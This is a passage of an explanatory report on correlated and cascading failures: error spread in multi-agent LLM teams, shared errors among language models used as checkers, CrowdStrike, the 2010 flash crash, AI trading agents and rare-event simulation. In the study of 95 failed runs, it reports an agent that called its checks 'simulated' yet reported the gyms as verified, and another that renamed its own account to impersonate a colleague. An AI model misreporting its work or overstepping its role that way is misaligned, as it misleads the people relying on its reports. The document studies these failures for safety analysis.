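All the agents in these tests used Qwen models, so the accuracy may not carry over to other model families. In the prediction test, the scoring model also received information about the intended error, with an instruction to ignore it. That information may still have influenced its scores.

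In the same experiments, errors did more harm when they came from a source that all agents shared. A factual error in the task given to every agent lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. This result differs greatly from that of the tracer experiment, but an agent's ordinary input carries less authority than its standing orders, and a team can answer correctly even when some of its agents have adopted the error.

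### When a chain corrects its errors

Later agents sometimes remove mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each later agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. Every answer received a score from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. Between the first and last answers, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three and from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two.

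They also followed individual unsupported claims from one answer to the next. Of these, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% were weakened, 21.3% stayed the same, and 7.3% became worse. The share that became worse fell from 8.9% at the first handoff to 5.6% at the second.

Some of the improvement came from agents deleting 11.4% of the claims. A shorter, vaguer answer can contain fewer unsupported claims and still be less useful. Agents also wrongly "corrected" another 3.8% of the claims. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769, slightly below the 0.792 of a single agent working alone.

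The choice of models explains another part. Judging by the reported scores, GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main experiment, and Llama, which had the fewest unsupported claims, always answered third. A falling score might therefore mean only that the better model came last. A second experiment varied the order, which helps to separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first but 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last, so reading other models' answers apparently helped it.

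A chain can also add errors, depending on the order of its models. Chains that started with Llama and finished with another model ended at 0.304 or 0.326, compared with 0.263 and 0.271 for chains that finished with Llama. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this to later agents adding errors when they rewrote a well-supported answer. Unsupported claims were also more common in answers that had drifted from the original question. So a chain is most likely to help if a stronger model checks a weaker one and keeps to the original question, and it may do harm if a weaker model rewrites a good answer.

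### What went wrong in 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. It traced 95 failed runs of six agent systems, taken from two public collections, back to the earliest error that led to each failure. This error typically arose 18% of the way through the run. The agents then reused it a median of five recorded times before the failure became visible. In most runs the error changed form, for instance from a mistaken belief into a message to another agent and then into an action.

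In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in front of it and never mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

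An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and in 34 runs the team tried again or changed its plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically rested on the same false belief, so the team soon got stuck again. The researchers estimated that returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, so a restart would have repeated it.

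Wang and colleagues also describe a case that shows how long a false belief can last. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

A language model, Claude, did the tracing, and the researchers have not compared its judgements with those of human annotators on the same task. In 88 of the runs, people had earlier marked the decisive steps, and Claude's starting points were within one step of these in 59% of cases. Exact figures such as the five hops are therefore less certain than the broad pattern of early errors and neglected evidence.

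The sample is also limited to failures, so it excludes any run in which a team noticed contradicting evidence, fixed the error and finished its task. The figures therefore describe failed teams and do not measure how often teams in general ignore evidence.

### Lost and incomplete messages

A team can also go wrong because a true message arrives late, incomplete or not at all. Researchers can study this before it happens in use by deliberately inserting a known fault, a method called fault injection. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in more than 29,000 runs covering 100 tasks. They interfered with requests for action, tool results, and evidence sent to the agent that makes the final check or decision.

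Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. That share rose to 76.2% when only part of a message was lost, because the receiving agent still got readable text and had no sign that anything was missing.

Layout made more difference than the model. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical teams. Almost all of this advantage appeared when the fault affected the evidence on its way to the last agent. In flat teams, that agent could often get the evidence by another route. Switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching to another language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

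This seems to conflict with the spreading model, in which more connections raise ρ and help an error grow. Bisconti and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which dense networks spread errors quickly but sparse ones make it harder for agents to correct each other. An extra connection protects the team if it provides another route to the original evidence, but not if it only repeats the same agent's claim. Zhou and colleagues found that a mechanism for recovering evidence stopped working once the fault had reached every available route.

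Developers can run such tests on their own teams of agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that inserts delays, timeouts and missing-tool errors, and marks each one in the log so that developers can follow its effects.

The results of such tests still need careful reading. He and colleagues inserted faults into 1,191 runs of single agents that used tools. In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, it came too late to prevent that first use, so counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would overstate how often agents ignored evidence they had already seen.

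### Do planted errors behave like natural ones?

The four main studies mean different things by "spread":

| Study | What the researchers measured | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Share of agents whose output states the error or depends on it | Planted |
| Yu and colleagues | Size of the change in the team's final output | Planted |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Change in unsupported claims from one answer to the next | The models' own mistakes |
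| Wang and colleagues | Number of times the error was passed on or reused before the failure showed | Mostly the agents' own mistakes |

In a chain of four agents, the first might get the date of a contract wrong, the next two repeat it, and the last look up the contract and correct it. By the first measure, the error reached three of the four agents. By the second, it hardly spread, because the final output is right. The third would show an improvement at the last step, and the fourth would exclude the run because the task succeeded. The figures from these studies therefore cannot be averaged into one rate of spread.

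Planted errors also differ in kind from natural ones. The tracer was a single false statement, which researchers can easily recognise in later messages. In the 95 failed runs, the largest group of original errors (42%) were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, and another 26% were fabrications, such as a search result that an agent never obtained. Searching for one false sentence would catch some of the fabrications but would often miss a poor plan, which can affect all the later work without any agent restating it.

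The evidence available to the agents also differs. Most of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but an agent that receives an outdated notice in its standing orders may have nothing to check it against, in which case following it is reasonable. Planted errors are useful for comparing layouts and filters because every team faces the same mistake at the same point, but they are a poor guide to how often a team will fail in ordinary work.

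A more realistic test would insert an error from a recorded failure into new runs at the step where it first arose, while keeping the contradicting evidence available to the agents. Researchers could then count the runs in which the team recovers, which are missing from a collection of failures.

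## Why do separate systems fail at the same time?

In the agent teams that Yu and colleagues tested, a factual error did far more harm when every agent received it with the task than when it entered through one agent and had to spread to the others. Engineers call the first case a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts or systems fail together because they share something.

Cutting the links between systems stops an error from spreading, but it doesn't protect systems that fail because of something they have in common. An analyst can distinguish these two kinds of failure by asking whether a system would still have failed on its own. Each rental car on the Washington ferries would have, because its own anti-theft device disabled it. Real events often involve both kinds. In the San Francisco blackout, the dark traffic signals affected all the Waymo cars in the area at once, and the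 queue for remote helpers then spread the problem from car to car.

### The arithmetic of a hidden shared condition

Suppose a bank uses three AI checkers to stop fraudulent payments, and each one misses 10% of them. If the checkers fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given fraudulent payment is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose that 5% of the fraudulent payments use a trick that appears in none of the checkers' training data. Each checker misses 90% of these. Its overall rate is still 10%, so its rate on the other 95% of payments must be lower:

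(0.10 − 0.05 × 0.90) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.058

The chance that all three miss the same payment is then:

0.05 × 0.90³ + 0.95 × 0.058³ ≈ 0.037

That is 3.7%, about 37 times the figure for independent checkers, and nearly all of it comes from the new trick. Testing each checker separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10%.

| Change the bank makes | Payments that every checker misses |
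|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Add a fourth checker with the same blind spot | 3.3% |
| Halve the share of payments that use the trick | 1.8% |
| Add a fourth checker that misses 10% of all payments, independently of the trick | 0.37% |

Comparing the checkers in pairs shows how often two fail together, but not how often all three do. In this example, any two of them fail together 4.4% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 (0 means independent, 1 means they always fail together). With those same pairwise figures, all three could fail at once anywhere from 0% to 4.4% of the time, so the bank has to count the triple failures directly.

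### What separate systems share

Two companies may license the same AI model, or buy different products built on the same model. Rival developers may train their models on overlapping text. Systems with nothing else in common may run in the same company's data centre or install the same update. A buyer can easily miss these links because a contract usually names the product but not everything it depends on.

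The best-known failure caused by a shared update did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file required the software to read 21 values, but the software supplied only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so CrowdStrike's tests had never exposed the mismatch.

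CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines, hospitals and banks owned some of them. Many of the machines crashed again on every restart, so staff had to repair them one by one. Some customers ran an older version of Falcon as a precaution, but this did not help them because configuration files went to every version at once.

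### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. If two firms use the same ranking, one takes the top candidate and the other takes the next, so a mistake in the ranking affects both. If each firm makes its own ranking, the firm that chooses later judges the remaining candidates independently.

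Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms using the same hiring algorithm can hire weaker candidates on average than if each relied on its own judgement, even when the algorithm is more accurate than that judgement. Each firm may still do best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so competition won't correct the problem. This loss can occur even if nothing malfunctions.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues divided how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. For the three fraud checkers above, this ratio would be 37. In the researchers' experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it to each task. Two firms with the same supplier do not necessarily make the same mistakes, so someone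 has to measure whether they do.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an early measurement of shared errors, compared 37 language models on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Even if each model were wrong half the time, independent errors would make all 37 miss the same question only about once in 137 billion questions. The models may have all missed some of these questions simply because they are very hard, but difficulty alone does not explain why all 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question and 36 did on six others.

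*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. It also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

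For larger groups of models, the most useful figure is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If that share is 5%, no method of voting or choosing among the models' answers can score above 95%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this share for 67 models. On open-ended mathematics and coding problems, estimates based on pairwise correlation were 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. On multiple-choice tests, the share was close to zero. A set of hard science questions switched from one pattern to the other when only the answer format changed. One likely reason is that when 67 models choose from a few options, at least one usually guesses correctly. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look more diverse than it is in open-ended work.

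The newest of these measurements concerns one model that checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models with downloadable weights, from five model families, judge true and false claims. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is exactly:

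p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The first part is what independent errors would produce, and the second is any overlap beyond that. Choosing a checker from a different family should shrink the second part, and it did in one set of measurements, where the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models' judgements it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

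A checker from a different model family may not reduce shared errors if it is less accurate. In an invented example, a model and a checker from the same family each accept 10% of false claims. Their errors have a correlation of 0.36, so they both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. A checker from another family has a lower correlation with the model, 0.26, but accepts 15% of false claims, and the share that both accept is 4.3%. Developers choosing a checker should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its maker.

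Gorbett and colleagues took both readings with probes, simple classifiers that extract a model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as errors in the written answers.

The formula needs claims whose truth is already known. For everyday use, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and nobody has to know which statement is true. The count of these cases is a lower bound on shared errors, because the check can't detect when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which is as consistent as answering correctly. After the researchers corrected for the models'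 tendency to answer yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the false agreement in written answers, depending on the dataset and method. The tests used fixed claims, and errors may overlap less when one model reviews another's longer work.

### A market crash made of sensible rules

Finance has the longest record of separate firms acting alike. In October 1987, investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in funds that used formulas to sell shares as prices fell, and these funds sold during that month's crash.

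The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 happened within minutes. Staff at the US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 PM, on a day when investors were already nervous, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

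High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them back and forth to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together kept only about 200. The program treated this volume as a sign of a busy market and sold faster. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

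By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, so staff could check for bad data or limit losses. So many paused that some shares had hardly any buyers left. Orders were then filled against placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

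The selling program set off a cascade, while the pauses came close to a common-cause failure. Each firm had a good reason to stop trading when prices looked wrong, but the firms had similar rules and saw the same prices. The regulators' 2010 report omits Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large sell orders that day that he intended to cancel.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

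Savers can now ask an AI agent to read the news, propose investments and place the trades. One company's chatbot accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026, according to figures cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market to test whether such agents would all sell at once.

Each client in the simulation has an agent that forms a view of 20 large American shares. The price movements come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to one provider's model, and part is specific to the client. Many agents also follow automatic rules, such as selling shares when the market becomes more volatile or halving a client's holdings after a 15% loss.

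Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents' views amount to when there are a great many clients:

1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

H measures how concentrated the providers are, and is the sum of their squared market shares, here 0.66. Kohli sets ρ, the share of the models' views that all providers have in common, at 0.48, and h, the share specific to the client, at 0.4. The result is 2.0, so millions of clients have about as many independent opinions as two people. Even with countless small providers, the figure would reach only 3.5, because the models would still have some views in common.

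In the simulation, greater concentration among providers did not deepen the market-wide falls. An agent that rates one share poorly sells it and buys another, so similar views move money between shares, not out of the market. The falls came from the automatic rules, which made agents cut their holdings at the same time. With agents managing 5% of the market, their trades alone pushed it down by at least 1.4% in the worst 1% of five-day periods, and with agents managing 15%, by at least 2.2%. Agents that checked their clients' accounts every day caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as deep as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser with the same views, which reviewed clients once a month on different days.

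Kohli then tested remedies on exactly the same simulated markets:

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | no measurable change |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | 12% deeper |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A limit on agents' trading when their total volume surges | 35% smaller |
| Different thresholds for different clients' automatic rules | 52% smaller |
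| The last three together | 63% smaller |

The three together had no measurable cost for clients. Using different thresholds worked best against rules triggered by volatility, while slower trading worked best against rules triggered by a client's losses.

Provider diversity did help when false news reached only one provider's model. When Kohli fed false pessimistic news to the dominant provider's model, the market fell by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the news went to one of ten equal providers. When it reached all the models, diversity made no difference.

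Kohli also concludes that similar views cause crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same shares together. The simulation supports this only in part. Stronger views increased crowding, and giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced it by 10% to 15%. But replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced it by only 5% when agents held strong views, and had no measurable effect otherwise. Most of the similarity seems to come from what the models have in common, which adding providers would not remove.

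In a simulated replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a 39.7% fall by another 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the low point in the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The simulated industry is hypothetical, and data on the trading of such agents do not yet exist at scale. The simulated agents also follow fixed equations instead of running language models, and nobody in the simulation trades against them for profit. The finding about concentration depends on an assumption about how prices respond to large orders.

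### When the model itself sells

Simulations with real language models show a danger that Kohli's equations leave out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) placed language-model agents in a simulated market where an ordinary selling program lowered prices by 2.6%. Once DeepSeek agents were losing money, they sold as prices fell. The fall became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini agents bought some of the cheaper shares, and it took 600 of them to cause a crash in 58% of runs.

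The agents also reacted to false news. After a replay of a fake press release about the company Emulex, 200 agents crashed the market in 92% of runs.

These results and Kohli's are compatible. Kohli's agents agree about which stocks are better, whereas the DeepSeek agents share a tendency to sell when prices fall, which acts like one of Kohli's automatic rules. A mix of models could therefore help if their tendencies differ as much as DeepSeek's and Gemini's did. But a company would have to test how each model behaves in a falling market, because a model's opinions in calm conditions are a poor guide to how it will trade in a fall.

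The type of AI also affects whether systems fail together. The European Central Bank simulated a setting in which investors can lose money if others withdraw first. Simple learning programs that improve by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to extreme runs, or mass withdrawals. Language models produced fewer runs, but their behavior was unpredictable and differed from one model to another. That variety makes it less likely that everyone withdraws at once, but it also makes supervisors' forecasts less reliable.

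### What regulators fear

In his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, given in Milan on 16 November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in the same way. A flaw in those models, or a manipulated input, could then disrupt whole markets. According to Barr, traders do not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

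Barr was also worried about bank deposits. An agent that manages a customer's savings could notice a better interest rate, or a sign of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he thinks that even legitimate agents could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards. Kohli's reassuring result about concentration may not apply to deposits, because moving them from one bank to another can start a run, whereas moving money between shares leaves the share index roughly unchanged.

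The Federal Reserve had just published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about herding, because the worries Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a warning closer to Barr's in *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech about agents in markets and payments.

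The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators. In June 2026, it published a consultation report proposing 12 "sound practices" for banks and other financial firms that use AI (FSB, 2026). The practices cover how a firm's board oversees AI and how staff manage each system from development to use. They also cover risks from outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The FSB released its guidance with the 12 practices in October (Lai, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). The FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard, according to its slides for a July event, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

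Advice to individual firms can reduce the number of faulty models, but one firm can't see how many rivals use the same model or selling rule. Kohli suggests that supervisors collect the total trades of all agents in encrypted form, to hide each client's trades. In 240 simulated markets with varied settings, an index based on these totals and public prices explained 56% of the variation in later falls, while the concentration of providers explained none. Counting only how many firms use each model might therefore not help supervisors predict these falls.

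### When sharing is the better choice

Relying on one system has strong arguments in its favor. A supplier with thousands of customers can afford more testing than each could alone, it learns from every customer's incidents, and one correction repairs every copy. Diversity also costs money because staff must understand and secure several systems. In Kohli's simulation, the strongest random noise in the agents' views cost clients 2.3% a year and made the falls deeper.

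In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals can either share one well-tested record system that is down 1% of the time, or each run their own system that is down 3% of the time, independently of the others.

| | One shared system | Ten separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals without records | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance that at least five are without records at once | 1% | about 1 in 185,000 |

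If each outage does the same harm regardless of how many other hospitals are down, the shared system is better because it causes a third as many outages. If patients can go to a neighbouring hospital, one outage does little harm but ten at once could be deadly, so the separate systems are better. That advantage shrinks quickly if the ten systems turn out to run in the same data centre.

A company can also keep the shared system and make its copies act at different times, as Kohli does by varying the thresholds. CrowdStrike could have sent its file to 1% of the affected computers first. If it had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. This is harder to do with security updates, because the computers still waiting remain open to the attack that the update is meant to stop.

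## How can simulation search for failures nobody has thought of?

Even with a gradual release, CrowdStrike would have learned about the fault in its file from computers that had crashed. A robotaxi company that learns about faults from crashes puts people in danger. In a simulation, engineers can let the car crash as often as they like and direct it towards combinations of events that nobody wrote down in advance.

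### How long it takes to wait for failures

A company could try to prove that its driverless cars are safe by driving them and counting deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how many miles this would take. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars had exactly this rate, the chance of a death in any one mile would be F = 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − F)ⁿ.

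The company needs a distance so long that cars this dangerous would be unlikely to cover it without killing anyone. For 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at this rate.

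*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect the 275 million figure, because it comes from the formula above. Kalra and Paddock used the normal distribution for the 8.8 billion figure, but they limit it to cases with more than 30 expected failures.

At the same pace, a fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But by then the public would already have been exposed to the risk, and the company may have changed the software. Deaths per mile also wouldn't measure the risk of jams in which hundreds of cars stop at once.

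### Searching for the most likely path to failure

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program searches for the most likely disturbances that would make a system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another pilot.

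Without the condition about likelihood, the search would be too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and no software could avoid the crash. The search therefore has this objective:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

Here s is the state of the simulation at each step, x is the disturbance, and p(x | s) is how likely that disturbance is in that state. Suppose two runs end in a crash. The first needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.005. The second needs two ordinary events with a probability of 0.5 each and a rare event with a probability of 0.001, which multiply to 0.00025. The search should return the first run because it is 20 times as likely.

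The program learns from a reward at every step equal to the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Logarithms are used because their sum is largest when the product of the probabilities is largest. The program also gets a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the failure was missed. A run in which two aircraft pass 200 feet apart is therefore penalized less than one in which they pass 2,000 feet apart, so the search can move toward a collision before it has found one.

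Lee and colleagues developed the method while testing prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave them the system as a finished program, and they could not see its internal state. The search therefore controlled only the starting values of the simulator's random number generator. Reusing the same values reproduced the same flight, so the search could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation.

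The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the encounters, while ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

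With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some arose from the way ACAS X coordinates aircraft, in which each pair exchanges messages to settle which one climbs and which one descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then an instruction to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. No component had failed, and a test with two aircraft could not have revealed the problem. The search found this interaction without a hint, but the developers of ACAS X already knew about it.

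The 18% doesn't measure the danger to passengers, because the search was designed to find failures. In nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about one in 5,700. If the search finds no failure, it may still have missed one.

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to find situations that one system handles and another does not. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 flight paths, from ten of the encounters, on which ACAS X had a near-collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The reverse search found 39 paths from 22 encounters. A company that retrains a driving model could use the same technique to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one does not.

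### Making rare events common

Adaptive stress testing finds an example of a failure but doesn't estimate how often failures happen. The simplest way to estimate that is to run many random simulations and count the failures. If the failure probability is p and there are N runs, the relative error of the estimate is about 1 ÷ √(N × p). *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) shows that estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a 10% error takes a million runs. These would contain about 100 failures, give or take 10. If each run takes a minute, one computer needs almost two years.

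Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies it to driving with this estimator:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σᵢ [p₀(Xᵢ) ÷ q(Xᵢ)] × 1(run i fails)

Xᵢ stands for everything random in run i, such as the positions, speeds and driving styles of the other cars. Its probability is p₀ in normal traffic and q in the altered traffic. The last factor is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. A failure that is 5,000 times as likely in the altered traffic therefore counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

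Suppose that the car in front brakes sharply in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the tested car then crashes one time in ten. The true crash probability is 1 in 100,000. An engineer makes the car in front brake sharply in half of all runs, so each of these runs has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 runs, there are about 50 crashes:

50 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00001

This is the right answer. In normal traffic, the engineer would need five million runs to see 50 crashes.

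The method can fail badly if the engineer overlooks another cause of crashes. Suppose a cyclist also appears from behind a parked van in one encounter out of 100,000, and the tested car always hits the cyclist. The true crash probability is now 2 in 100,000. If the engineer leaves cyclists as rare as they are in normal traffic, a batch of 1,000 runs will probably contain none. The estimate will still be about 1 in 100,000, half the true value, and the results won't reveal the error. In about one batch out of 200, a cyclist will appear in a run without sharp braking. Because such a run has a weight of about 2, the estimate will then jump to about 2 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. These errors cancel out over very many batches, but an engineer usually has only one.

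The 2018 work on driving chooses the altered traffic using the cross-entropy method. The computer runs a batch of simulations, picks out the most dangerous ones, changes the traffic to make runs like these more common, and then repeats the process with the new traffic. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes a similar sequence for robots and other AI-controlled machines: find the region where failures are likely, concentrate the tests there, and then calculate the probability of failure.

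*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) points out that existing versions of the method also do not scale to systems that make many decisions in a row. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. A run of 100 steps has a weight of nearly 14,000 if each step has a weight of 1.1, but about 0.00003 if each has a weight of 0.9, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues propose choosing the alteration at each step according to the state of the simulation.

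### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. Engineers first used it for tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes, although *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to a much older technique called splitting.

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often a car hits a pedestrian, and records the smallest gap between them in each simulated run. The first stage is 1,000 random runs. In the 100 runs with the smallest gaps, the car comes within, say, five metres of the pedestrian, so the chance of a gap that small is about 1 in 10.

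The second stage makes small random changes to these 100 runs, such as having the pedestrian step out slightly earlier. If a change widens the gap beyond five metres, the method discards it and counts the earlier run again. It also rejects some changes that make the circumstances less likely, so that the runs keep the same mix of circumstances as real encounters with gaps below five metres. After 900 new runs, the method ranks all 1,000, and the 100 with the smallest gaps set the next limit.

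| Stage | New runs | Gap in the closest tenth of runs (invented) | Chance of a gap this small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5 metres or less | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 2 metres or less | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 0.5 metres or less | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 900 | contact | 1 in 10,000 |

The four probabilities multiply to the final answer:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The engineer has needed 3,700 runs, but the estimate is less accurate than one from a million plain runs. If the runs within each stage were independent, its relative error would be about 19%, and plain simulation would need about 280,000 runs to match it. For an error of 10%, subset simulation would need about 13,000 runs and plain simulation a million. The actual reduction in runs is smaller because, as Zuev notes, each new run resembles the one it came from and so adds less information.

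The advantage grows as the failure becomes rarer. Zuev tried the method on a simple mathematical problem with a known answer of 1 in 10 billion. With 9,100 runs, it gave 1.58 in 10 billion. Plain simulation with the same number of runs would almost certainly have given zero.

Subset simulation works only if near misses lead towards the failure. A car that misreads a stop sign with a certain sticker on it might pass every pedestrian at a safe distance until it meets that sticker. A search that favours small gaps between car and pedestrian would then move towards other, less important crashes. Adaptive stress testing has the same weakness when it relies on how close each miss was. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to handle systems that can fail in several unconnected ways.

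### Training traffic to cause crashes

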